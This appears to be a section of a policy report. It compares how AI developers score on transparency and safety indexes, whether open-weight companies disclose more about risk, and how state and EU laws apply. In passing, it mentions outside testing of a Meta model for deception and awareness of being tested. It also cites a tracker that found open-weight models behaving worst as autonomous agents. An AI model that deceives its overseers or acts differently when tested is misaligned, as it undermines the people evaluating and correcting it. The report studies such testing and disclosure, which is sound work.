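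On risk tests, the Gemma card reports "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but gives no figures. The Stanford scorers wanted something like the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Gemini 2.5 also got zero, although Google had reported results for the four severe dangers. The scorers refused the point because Google gave no precise results for the six kinds of harmful content, which made up most of the list. So Google disclosed more about Gemini's gravest risks than the Gemma card does about Gemma's, a difference the two zeros don't show.

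Google said that several outside groups, including a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5, but it would not name them. Gemma's model card mentions Google's internal safety teams and a mix of automated and human tests. It does not name an outside tester or say that there was none.

On safeguards, the Gemma card compares Gemma 4 with Gemma 3. This shows whether the newer model behaves better, but not how much of any improvement came from safety training. The scorers had already rejected a comparison between Gemini versions for this reason.

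Google did run all the tests without safety filters, which suits an open-weight model because people who download Gemma can leave the filters out. The Stanford index has no point for this or for tests in which a developer fine-tunes its own open model to find the worst case, though a model card may report such tests.

Google would have scored three more points on these eight indicators with Gemma 4, all for facts that come with the weights or are hard to hide once the weights are public. It would have gained no points on risk. The effect on Google's total of 41 is harder to guess, because nearly half of those points are for downstream matters, where some of Google's answers concern the apps and services built around Gemini.

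### Flagships or every release?

Scoring companies on their flagship models makes them easier to compare. If companies could choose which model was scored, they would presumably choose the one with the best documentation. For example, a Stanford score for Meta based on its small but very open MobileLLM would have been a poor guide to the models that most of Meta's users have. Averaging across all of a company's releases has a similar problem, since ten well-documented small models could offset one large model with hardly any documentation.

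Rating every model would also take a lot of work. The 2025 Stanford index took its team a year, and it covered only one model per company. Gemma 4 alone comes in five sizes, and Nvidia has announced three Nemotron 3.5 models since October. Full scores for all these models would often be out of date before anyone could publish them.

Some of this work is avoidable. A company's whistleblower policy doesn't change from model to model, so rating a company's second model would not require 100 new answers. AI agents could also help, although the one the Stanford team used returned some irrelevant material that an expert had to remove.

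Narrower scores for single releases already exist. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, rates the summaries of training data that European law requires. According to its entry for *Gemma 4*, Google last updated the summary on 31 July 2026 and the lab evaluated it four days later, though rating one document is much quicker than rating a whole company. On the section about the document itself, Google scored about 89 out of 100 for transparency and 66 for usefulness.

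Another argument for flagships is that a company's most capable model is the one most likely to be dangerous. This is reasonable at any one moment, but open models catch up. Google's reports on its own models give these results:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (hard questions from many academic fields) | 17.8% | 19.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.0% | 84.3% |

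In April 2026, Google let anyone download Gemma 4, which did about as well on these two tests as Google's 2025 flagship. Stronger models were already available to the public, so Gemma 4 added less danger than it would have a year earlier. But Google can't monitor or block people who run Gemma 4 on their own computers, as it can with Gemini users.

Other developers also draw on unrated releases. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another company's model, cites Nvidia's training datasets and software and OpenAI's code for gpt-oss. The citations don't show how much that company relied on these releases, but they suggest that the releases matter beyond their direct users.

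A sensible compromise would be to score each company's most capable model and, if its weights are not public, the company's most capable open-weight model too. Meta and IBM would have needed only one score each in 2025, because their flagships were open. Google would have needed a second score for Gemma 3, and OpenAI would need a second for gpt-oss in the next edition. This would keep scores mostly comparable and add far less work than scoring every release. Nvidia, Microsoft and Ai2 would still be left out unless the Stanford team also changed its rules on which developers to include.

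## Do companies that release weights disclose more about risk?

Companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points out of 100 on the 2025 Stanford index, compared with 34.9 for companies with closed ones. But the open companies lead because they disclose more about how they trained their models and what is in them. On the 22 indicators that deal most directly with risk and safeguards, the closed companies averaged slightly more, 10.6 points to 9.6.

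These averages cover companies in four countries. Only two American companies on the index, IBM and Meta, had flagship models with open weights. IBM earned all five points for disclosing risks, and Meta earned one. On the FLI index, which does not rate IBM, developers known for open weights score about a full grade lower than the others. The scorecards therefore give little reason to expect an American company that releases weights to disclose more about risk.

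### Where the open companies' lead comes from

The five open-weight companies on the Stanford index are IBM (95), AI21 Labs (66), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). Without IBM, their average drops to 38.8, only about four points above the closed companies' average. The closed companies have a higher median, at 37 compared with 32 for all five open-weight companies.

Wan and colleagues point out that the open companies fall into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs average 80.5, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, average 29.7. One passage of the paper gives these averages as 82.5 and 25.3, which don't match the final scores. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, open developers also tended to score higher, though by less in 2024. In all three years, the top-ranked developer had an open flagship model and the bottom-ranked developer had a closed one.

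The table below splits the 2025 result by topic. The percentages are averages calculated from the company scores in Wan and colleagues' charts.

| Topic | Open (5) | Open without IBM (4) | Closed (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 51.7% | 39.6% | 17.7% |
| Data properties | 32.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Compute | 40.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Model information | 80.0% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| Model access | 60.0% | 50.0% | 28.1% |
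| Capabilities | 60.0% | 56.3% | 28.1% |
| Risks | 40.0% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Model mitigations | 32.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Release | 72.5% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| Usage data | 20.0% | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Impact | 34.3% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 40.0% | 25.0% | 44.6% |
| Model behavior policy | 80.0% | 75.0% | 59.4% |
| Acceptable use policy | 64.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Downstream mitigations | 64.0% | 55.0% | 82.5% |

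The open companies are far ahead on model information and well ahead on data, computing power and capabilities. Their lead on risks is narrower, and it disappears when IBM is excluded. The closed companies lead on five topics, four of which concern safeguards, rules on use, or monitoring for problems after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers has more of these measures to describe.

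Stanford CRFM reports that the open companies led in all three domains of the index. Their downstream lead must be tiny, though, because the closed companies earned 50% of the points on the six downstream topics in the table, while the open companies earned 48%.

The 22 risk indicators combine four topics: risks, model mitigations, post-deployment monitoring and downstream mitigations. On the other 78 indicators, the open companies averaged 40.4 points and the closed ones 24.3, so the open companies' whole 15-point lead comes from indicators that aren't mainly about risk. It would also be reasonable to count only the ten indicators for risks and model mitigations, and on those the open companies are just ahead, with 3.6 points to 3.4. Either way, the difference on risk is too small to mean much with thirteen companies.

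Open companies also disclose more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Excluding IBM, they earned 56% of the points for capabilities and 25% of the points for risks, while the closed companies earned about 28% for each. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies generally disclose more about capabilities because good results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue the company. Companies that release their weights still have both incentives.

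### What the weights reveal by themselves

Open weights and transparency are linked partly because releasing a model's weights automatically discloses some facts about it. The weights are stored as large grids of numbers, so anyone with the file can count them to find the model's size. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, holds about 16.8 million weights. The company also has to publish the model's design if it wants people to run the model, as with Gemma 4.

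Three Stanford indicators largely reward releasing weights. They cover open weights, basic properties such as size, and a detailed description of the architecture. All five open companies earned all three points. Among the eight closed companies, only Writer earned any, for basic properties. These indicators account for 2.9 points of the open companies' 15-point average lead, or about a fifth of it.

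Most of the rest depends on the company's choices. For example, the weights don't show how much text a company used for training, yet four of the five open companies disclosed this and only one closed company did. AI21 Labs, the fifth open company, reported 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Companies that publish weights may be more used to writing for researchers, or may worry less about competitors copying their methods, but the index can't show which.

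No risk indicator gives automatic credit in this way, because nothing in the weights shows what tests the company ran or what it found.

### The risk indicators one by one

For most of the indicators on risks and model mitigations, the paper names the companies that earned the point, and the topic scores are enough to work out the rest. The next table shows how many companies earned the point on seven of these indicators.

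| What the company disclosed | Open (of 5) | Closed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered | 4 | 5 |
| Results of its risk tests at release | 2 | 2 |
| The outside parties it hired to assess risks | 2 | 3 |
| Its safeguards | 3 | 5 |
| Which risk each safeguard addresses | 2 | 3 |
| How well the safeguards worked | 1 | 2 |
| How it protects the weights from theft | 2 | 6 |

In every row where the open column shows a 2, the two companies are IBM and AI21 Labs. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba together earned three of the 21 points available to them in this table. Meta and DeepSeek each earned one for listing the risks they considered, and DeepSeek earned another for listing its safeguards. Among the closed companies, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned all seven points, and they are the only two that published the results of their risk tests.

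The closed companies lead on model mitigations because of the theft indicator in the last row. Without it, the open companies would have 30% of the points and the closed ones 31%. Theft matters to an open developer only before release, so missing this point is less serious for Meta than failing to report whether its safety training works.

The rows on test results and the effect of safeguards are the most useful to someone deciding whether to build on a model. Few companies disclosed this information, whether or not they released weights. Knowing only that a company's weights were public was not enough to make a good guess about whether it had disclosed this information.

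### Only two American companies

Nine of the thirteen companies on the Stanford index are American. The two with open flagship models, IBM and Meta, average 60% on risks, and the seven with closed flagships average 31%. But IBM scored 100% and Meta scored 20%, so the open average describes neither company. If IBM had declined to take part, as Nvidia and Microsoft did, the American open-weight average would have been 20%, which is lower than the closed average.

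On mitigations, the two groups score similarly even with IBM included. The American open companies average 40% (IBM scores 80% and Meta zero), and the closed companies average 43%.

Wan and colleagues also measured how often each pair of companies received the same mark. IBM and Meta matched on only 36 of the 100 indicators. Given their totals, IBM must have earned every point Meta earned, plus 64 more. Meta matched Alibaba and xAI on 75 indicators each, although Alibaba's flagship was open, like Meta's, and xAI's was closed. An American buyer can therefore infer very little about what else IBM or Meta will disclose from the fact that both publish weights.

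### Business customers and questionnaires

Whether a company sells to businesses predicts its score better than whether it releases weights. Wan and colleagues classed a company as selling to businesses if it offered developers paid API access to its flagship model but had no consumer app on the Google Play Store. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon met this test and averaged 68 points, while the other nine companies averaged 28.6.

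A business that builds a service on someone else's model, such as a bank, takes on some of the legal and practical risk if the model goes wrong, so it may want to know what the training data contained and which safeguards it still has to add. Someone who uses a free chatbot at home has less use for those details.

The table below separates the two effects. The figures are again averages calculated from the individual scores.

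| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell to businesses** | IBM, AI21 Labs | Writer, Amazon |
| Total score | 80.5 | 55.5 |
| Risks | 80% | 40% |
| Model mitigations | 70% | 50% |
| **Other companies** | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney, xAI |
| Total score | 29.7 | 28.0 |
| Risks | 13% | 23% |
| Model mitigations | 7% | 37% |

Among the companies that don't sell mainly to businesses, open and closed companies have almost the same total scores, but the closed ones disclose more about risks and much more about mitigations. Among those that do sell mainly to businesses, the open companies score higher on every measure. The combination of open weights and business customers may encourage disclosure, but with only two companies in each of the four groups, IBM's unusual score is enough to produce this result.

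Good risk disclosure is associated with more than having business customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have consumer apps as well as business customers, and both score 60% on risks and 80% on mitigations. They make some of the most capable models and have published detailed reports on dangerous capabilities for years. Among companies like these, being at the frontier may matter more than the kind of customer they have. But xAI scored only 0% on risks and Google only 20%, though both also build very capable models.

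Writing one's own report to the index also goes with a higher score. The seven companies that did so averaged 54 points and the six that didn't averaged 25. All four business sellers are in the first group, which makes the two effects hard to separate:

- The business sellers, which all wrote reports, averaged 68 points overall and 60% on risks.
- Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote reports but don't sell mainly to businesses. They averaged 35.7 points and 33% on risks.
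- The six companies that did neither averaged 25 points and 13% on risks.

A company that writes its own report can reveal information that outsiders could not have found. But companies that agree to write one may already be more forthcoming. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as code or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. Since the index team could have found all of this material without the companies' help, at least part of the gap reflects a real difference between the companies.

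Whether a company wrote a report does little to explain why open companies score higher, because they were only slightly more likely to write one. Three of the five open companies did, compared with four of the eight closed ones. Among companies that wrote reports, the open ones averaged 64 and the closed ones 46.8. Among those that didn't, the open ones averaged 29 and the closed ones 23.

### The opposite result on the FLI index

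The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* graded eight companies on a scale where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1. The four known for open-weight models averaged about 1.06: Meta (1.10) and the Chinese companies Z.ai (1.12), DeepSeek (1.02) and Alibaba Cloud (0.98). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose flagship models were closed, averaged 2.06.

The gap appears in every domain. The averages below come from converting the published letter grades into points.

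| Domain | Open-weight four | Closed four | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.08 | 2.33 | 1.25 |
| Current harms | 1.23 | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.50 | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Existential safety | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.08 | 1.93 | 0.85 |
| Information sharing | 1.35 | 2.68 | 1.33 |

Releasing weights makes it very hard for a company to do well on one of the index's indicators, which covers whether the company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on new examples). But this indicator can't explain much of the overall difference in scores, because it belongs to the current harms domain, where the gap is smallest.

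The information sharing domain covers things like the standing instructions a company gives its model, its reports to governments about incidents, and its position on safety laws. Companies get no credit in this domain for publishing weights, training data or architecture. Meta got a D- in it in December 2025, the lowest grade of the eight companies, even though its flagship model was the only American one on the list that anyone could download.

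Nationality is a bigger problem for the comparison, because three of the four open-weight developers are Chinese and the institute warns that Chinese and American companies are hard to compare fairly. Voluntary safety promises are common in the United States, while Chinese companies rely more on government rules and draft standards. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each got an F for safety frameworks and Z.ai got a D-, but these grades may reflect Chinese regulation as much as open weights.

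Meta is the only American open-weight developer in the comparison. It scored far below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but almost the same as xAI (1.17), which kept its flagship model closed. The FLI index contradicts the idea that open developers are generally more careful or forthcoming, but it can't show that releasing weights makes a company less careful or forthcoming.

SaferAI's ratings show less of a pattern. In the March 2026 version of the study by Stelling and colleagues, Meta scored 21% and Nvidia 16%, on either side of the 18% median. Google and Microsoft, which keep their main models closed, scored 20% and 18%. OpenAI and Anthropic scored much higher, at 33% and 34%, but most of the closed developers scored lower than those two.

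Closed developers again score higher on the White House commitments. In the scores that Wang and colleagues published, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI average 77.8%, while Meta, IBM and Nvidia average 56.7%. But Apple, which is not known for releasing its models' weights either, came last of the sixteen companies with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and membership separates high scorers from low ones better than release policy does.

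### Meta, Google and IBM across the scorecards

The scorecards rank the same three companies in different orders. The table includes the AI Lab Watch and European openness results for comparison.

| Scorecard | Meta | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford index 2025, total | 31 | 41 | 95 |
| Stanford index 2025, risks | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Stanford index 2025, model mitigations | 0% | 40% | 80% |
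| FLI index, December 2025 | 1.10 | 2.08 | Not rated |
| SaferAI, March 2026 | 21% | 20% | Not rated |
| White House commitments, end of 2024 | 66.7% | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 5% | 21% | Not rated |
| European openness index, place in August 2026 | 86 (Llama 4) | 83 (Gemma 3) | 71 (Granite 4.0) |

Google beats Meta on most of these measures, but its lead varies widely. Google scores four times as high as Meta on AI Lab Watch, mainly because that site gives credit for safety research and tests for dangerous capabilities. The FLI panel also considers both. SaferAI looks only at the text of a company's safety framework, where Meta's detailed threat scenarios make up for its vague remedies. Readers interested in Meta's promises therefore need a different score from those interested in its testing.

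Google leads Meta by ten points on the Stanford index, but here too the gap understates how much their marks differ. How closely their marks match implies that both earned 20 of the same points, Meta earned 11 that Google missed, and Google earned 21 that Meta missed. At least three of Meta's 11 come from releasing its weights. The two companies tie on risks, although Google also reported results for severe dangers, which the scorers found incomplete.

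IBM scores 64 points higher than Meta on the Stanford index but about 13 percentage points lower in the White House study. One reason is that training data, labour and computing power make up much of the Stanford index but hardly feature in the White House commitments. The White House indicators give more weight to red-teaming and sharing risk information, and Meta did better than IBM on both.

The scores also come from different dates. The White House scores describe the end of 2024, and in that year's edition of the Stanford index, IBM was only four points ahead of Meta. IBM's record score and the collapse in Meta's score both came later. A reader who compared the published totals without checking the dates would mistake a change over time for a disagreement between the scorers.

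### Other studies

Few studies directly compare risk documents by release type. The closest earlier work, the study of 40 language models from 2019 to 2023, found that developers often released weights but not their safety evaluations. That finding fits the Stanford result for Meta and Alibaba better than the one for IBM, but the field has changed a good deal since then.

More recently, in December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* on a project that compared how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Open-weight models did worst. The project measured behavior rather than disclosure, and a company could publish a frank and detailed account of a model that behaves badly. But if open-weight models are more likely to misbehave, the people who download them need such an account more.

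In Stanford HAI's article on the index, the researchers say that the average is "prone to misunderstanding" and advise caution in assuming that a company with open weights will be open about its practices or its effect on society. They were writing about transparency in general, but their point applies more strongly to risk, where the averages barely differ.

### Meta with open and closed weights

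With so few companies to compare, it helps to follow one over time. Meta's flagship model had open weights in every edition of the Stanford index, yet the company's score roughly halved between 2024 and 2025. Even allowing for the stricter questions, its release policy can't explain its earlier high scores.

Mistral is a partial counterexample, because its score fell even further when it switched to a closed flagship. It lost 15 points in the upstream domain alone. But Mistral also stopped writing its own report, which probably lowered its score somewhat regardless of what it did with its weights.

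Meta's release policy also changed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged the company on Muse Spark, the flagship that replaced Llama 4. Muse Spark was almost certainly closed at the time, since Meta had not yet released any open Muse models. In September, Mozilla wrote that a major American lab had "returned to open weights" in the previous six weeks. Mozilla did not name the lab, but the timing fits Meta.

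Meta's grade rose while its flagship model was closed. Meta scored 1.06 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and 1.10 that December, both times with the open-weight Llama 4. In July 2026 it scored 1.32, a D+, and moved from sixth place to fourth. The table shows the change by domain.

| Domain | December 2025 (Llama 4) | July 2026 (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
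| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |

The improvements are mostly in the domains closest to risk disclosure. The panel noted that Meta had run more internal tests and brought in more outside testers, although it had omitted tests for manipulation. The drop in the current harms score has more to do with what happened to users than with disclosure. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and the institute had also added indicators for incidents and military use since the previous edition.

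Meta's disclosures about outside testing changed the most. It had named no outside testers for Llama 4. For Muse Spark, the institute's evidence lists eight:

- Scale AI tested whether the model refused harmful requests, and Handshake AI tested whether people could trick it into complying.
- Apollo Research looked for deception and for signs that the model knew it was under test.
- Irregular tested its hacking abilities.
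- Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked with Meta on biological risks.

Meta gave some of these testers a version of the model without safety training, which they need to find out how much the model could help someone who had got past the safeguards. It also said that the outside tests were complete before the model went into wide use inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside tests for GPT-5.5 finished only after wide internal use had begun. However, Meta did not say whether the testers had financial ties to the company or were free to publish their findings.

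So Meta disclosed more about the risks of a model it kept on its own servers than about Llama 4, whose weights it released to the public. The reverse would be better, because Meta can't recall Llama 4.

We can't conclude that closing the weights led Meta to disclose more, because several other things changed in the same period. The panel noticed a different attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a change in Meta's leadership. Meta had also rewritten its safety framework. And California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a summary of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by the time they release a new model, whether or not the weights are public. Muse Spark may have had better documents because it was newer, more capable and released under stricter laws.

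Meta's higher grade and its move up to fourth place also shouldn't count in favor of open-weight development. Meta is best known for open-weight models, but the testing parts of its score describe a model that nobody outside the company could download when the panel graded it.

Since then, Meta has released both kinds of model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered an updated Muse Spark 1.1 in July. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Meta introduced the more powerful Muse Wonder on 12 October, it had not said whether it would publish the weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open three days later.

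Muse Spark Open allows a better comparison because Meta released it only months after Muse Spark, a closed model from the same family, and under the same Californian law. Meta published a safety and preparedness report for the closed model and promised to publish a full evaluation report for the open one after releasing its weights. If the second report names the outside testers and gives results in similar detail, Meta's poor record with Llama 4 probably had little to do with open weights. A much less detailed report, or one published long after most people have downloaded the model, would be some evidence that Meta puts less effort into documenting models whose weights it releases.

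## Have the scores changed what companies disclose?

Companies have published some new facts in response to scorecard requests, mainly about labour, computing power and the security of model weights. There is much less evidence that scores have led Meta or Google to disclose more about the risks of their open models. Some of what companies disclosed for the Stanford index in 2024 was missing a year later.

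Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some of the same information. But most American open-weight models probably fall below the thresholds in the two state laws.

### How a score could work

The scorers can't make a company answer, so a score has to work through people whose opinions the company cares about. A low ranking might embarrass executives. A bank choosing a model could require a minimum score, and a pension fund could raise a poor one with management. Engineers who want to publish test results could cite the score when arguing with the company's lawyers. Lawmakers could turn an indicator into a legal duty, and the company's opinion of the score would then matter much less.

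The best evidence that companies respond comes from 2024, when the Stanford team first asked them to write their own reports. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that was scored in both 2023 and 2024 disclosed something new. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for about half their points. Companies also set up internal procedures for answering the questions.

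The index almost certainly caused these disclosures, since they appeared in reports that companies wrote for it. But few of them were about risk. Several companies said they did not use human labour to create training data, which is easy to admit. Others disclosed their computing power and hardware for the first time, or explained how they enforce their rules on use.

Some of this openness was temporary. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it reported none of these for its newer model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025.

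The security of model weights is a more recent example, and one more closely related to risk. At the end of 2024, the study of the White House commitments found that most of the sixteen signatories had published nothing on the subject. In 2025, eight of the thirteen companies on the Stanford index earned the point for it. Wan and colleagues say the index led some of them to make new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But IBM, which is in both, scored zero out of three in the White House study and later earned the Stanford point.

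Companies have also begun to acknowledge what they withhold. Amazon did so on 33 indicators in 2025, Google on 30 and Anthropic on 27. These acknowledgments earned no points, but they show readers that the company considered the question and decided not to answer.

### Low scorers rose and high scorers fell

Six companies appear in all three editions of the Stanford index. The table shows how their scores changed between 2023 and 2025.

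| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

The two companies that started lowest gained the most, and the two that started highest lost points. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. That would explain why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in the end. If so, a scorecard can embarrass a company into improving a very low score but gives it little reason to maintain a high one.

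Part of the pattern could be chance, because unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the middle when measured again. The questions also changed. But all six companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, whereas growing pressure from the index would probably have raised their scores.

Fewer companies now take part, too. Fourteen wrote reports for Stanford in 2024 and seven in 2025, and all seven had done so the year before. Nvidia and Microsoft declined and have no score, which probably hurts their reputations less than a low score would.

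The Future of Life Institute has had more success getting companies to answer its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition completed it, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had shown little or no interest at first.

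Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing this. Reviewers for the same edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached dangerous thresholds. Meta's overall grade still rose, so companies can evidently become more willing to answer a survey while committing to less.

### Replies from the companies

IBM has publicized its score of 95 in an article from IBM Research. In advertising for its Granite models, which Wan and colleagues quote, IBM says "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust" and points out that some models learned from pirated data. IBM clearly thinks business customers care about such things. Its marketing doesn't show that any customer chose Granite because of the score, or that buyers require a minimum score.

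It is also unclear how much IBM changed because of the index. IBM probably already had much of the information that went into its 2025 report, and published it in the Stanford team's format because the team asked.

Nvidia's safety framework cites SaferAI's rating method but still received a low score. Meta wrote its own report for Stanford's transparency index in both 2024 and 2025, but its score fell.

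Mistral, the French developer of open models, disputed the criteria after the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade. The company told Axios that the approach penalises open-source work, because businesses that download its models can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection is reasonable for controls that only make sense on a developer's own servers. But Mistral could publish the results of its risk tests without restricting anyone's use of the weights, and it didn't answer the institute's survey.

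### An older index of technology companies

Ranking Digital Rights began scoring internet and telephone companies on their commitments to privacy and freedom of expression before any of the AI scorecards existed. In an account published by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, the project said it had found meaningful improvements at 17 of the 22 companies it ranked in both 2017 and 2018.

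This is a much better record than the Stanford index has had since 2024, but it is the project's own count, with no comparison to similar companies that nobody ranked. European companies and their American competitors were also preparing for the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in May 2018, and that would have led to some changes in privacy policies anyway.

At least one investor has used the older index's scores. New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Corporate Accountability Index* quotes Danielle Essink of the asset manager Robeco, who called the index a key resource for assessing companies in Robeco's discussions with them about data privacy since 2016. Her statement doesn't show that any company changed a policy as a result.

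The Ranking Digital Rights index also had some influence on lawmaking. According to the organization, a study that adapted the index's method to New York City's internet providers helped inform a 2018 city bill. The bill was meant to stop cable companies from refusing service to customers who wouldn't consent to having their personal information collected.

Wan and colleagues say the first edition of the Stanford index also contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. But some of the index team have also advised lawmakers directly, so it is hard to separate the influence of their scores from that of their advice. Bommasani, a lead author of the index, helped write the EU's Code of Practice and the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*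 (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report after vetoing an earlier AI bill. Percy Liang, another member of the index team, also co-wrote it.

### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the main laws. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both define the most advanced models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training and place their main duties on developers with large revenues. The EU's AI Act has lower thresholds and no revenue test.

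| Law | Threshold | Main public disclosure | Exemption for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, and whether outsiders evaluated the model | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | Much the same as California | None |
| AI Act (EU), basic duties | 10²³ operations | Summary of training data | Partial |
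| AI Act (EU), duties for systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office | Summary of training data; most safety documents go to regulators | None |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. CSIS gives the date as January 2027, which is when New York's law starts.

The EU exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and business customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Google did for Gemma 4. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. Apache 2.0 should qualify, but Meta's own licence probably doesn't.

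### Which American open models are covered?

Initial training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data, which allows a rough estimate of the total computation for several models. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so counting all the weights gives an upper limit.

| Model | Estimate for initial training | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (states)? |
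|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B (IBM) | 5.66 × 10²³, as IBM reported | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Uses about 5 billion weights per token, so 10²⁵ would take over 300 trillion tokens | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 10²⁵ would take about 54 trillion tokens | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | At most about 5 × 10²⁵ for Scout and Maverick together | Unclear | No |
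| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | At most about 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | Probably not |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 10²⁶ would take at least 20 trillion tokens | Unclear | Unclear |

The Llama 4 figure assumes that Meta's chips ran at full speed for all 7.38 million hours, which no chips do in practice. Later training adds to these totals, but only an unusually large amount would put Gemma or gpt-oss over the state threshold.

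According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By those estimates, OpenAI was the only one of the seven main American open-weight developers with a model over the state's compute threshold, and that model was closed. Google and Meta may also have models above it, since outsiders can only estimate what companies don't disclose. IBM meets the revenue threshold, but none of its Granite models is close to the compute threshold. Ai2 is below both.

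The state laws therefore have much the same gap as the Stanford index. A company covered because of its largest closed model can still release a smaller open model without the documents the laws require for the larger one. New York's legislators considered a lower threshold for models trained on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, but removed it from the final text.

A threshold based on computing power also becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as training becomes more efficient. Newsom warned in his earlier veto that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the largest ones. The EU partly addresses this by allowing its AI Office to designate a model below the threshold. California considered letting its attorney general propose extending the law to smaller developers, but dropped the idea.

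### Meta and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models are broad, and the Code of Practice gives companies a detailed way to meet them. Google, IBM and OpenAI signed the code, which is voluntary. Meta did not, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

There is some evidence that the code has affected what companies write. Wan and colleagues note that Google's latest safety framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code. Signatories also scored 11.2 points higher than other companies on the 2025 Stanford index, but the code came out too late to explain the gap. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

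The rules give the public less information than their length might suggest, because the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document for regulators. The Act's penalties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the research for the last Stanford edition, so that edition can't show whether enforcement changes what companies disclose.

### Federal attempts to override the states

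The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override those laws.

Several bills would require disclosure. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to their announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, the bill would require risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. The advocacy group ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior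 Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

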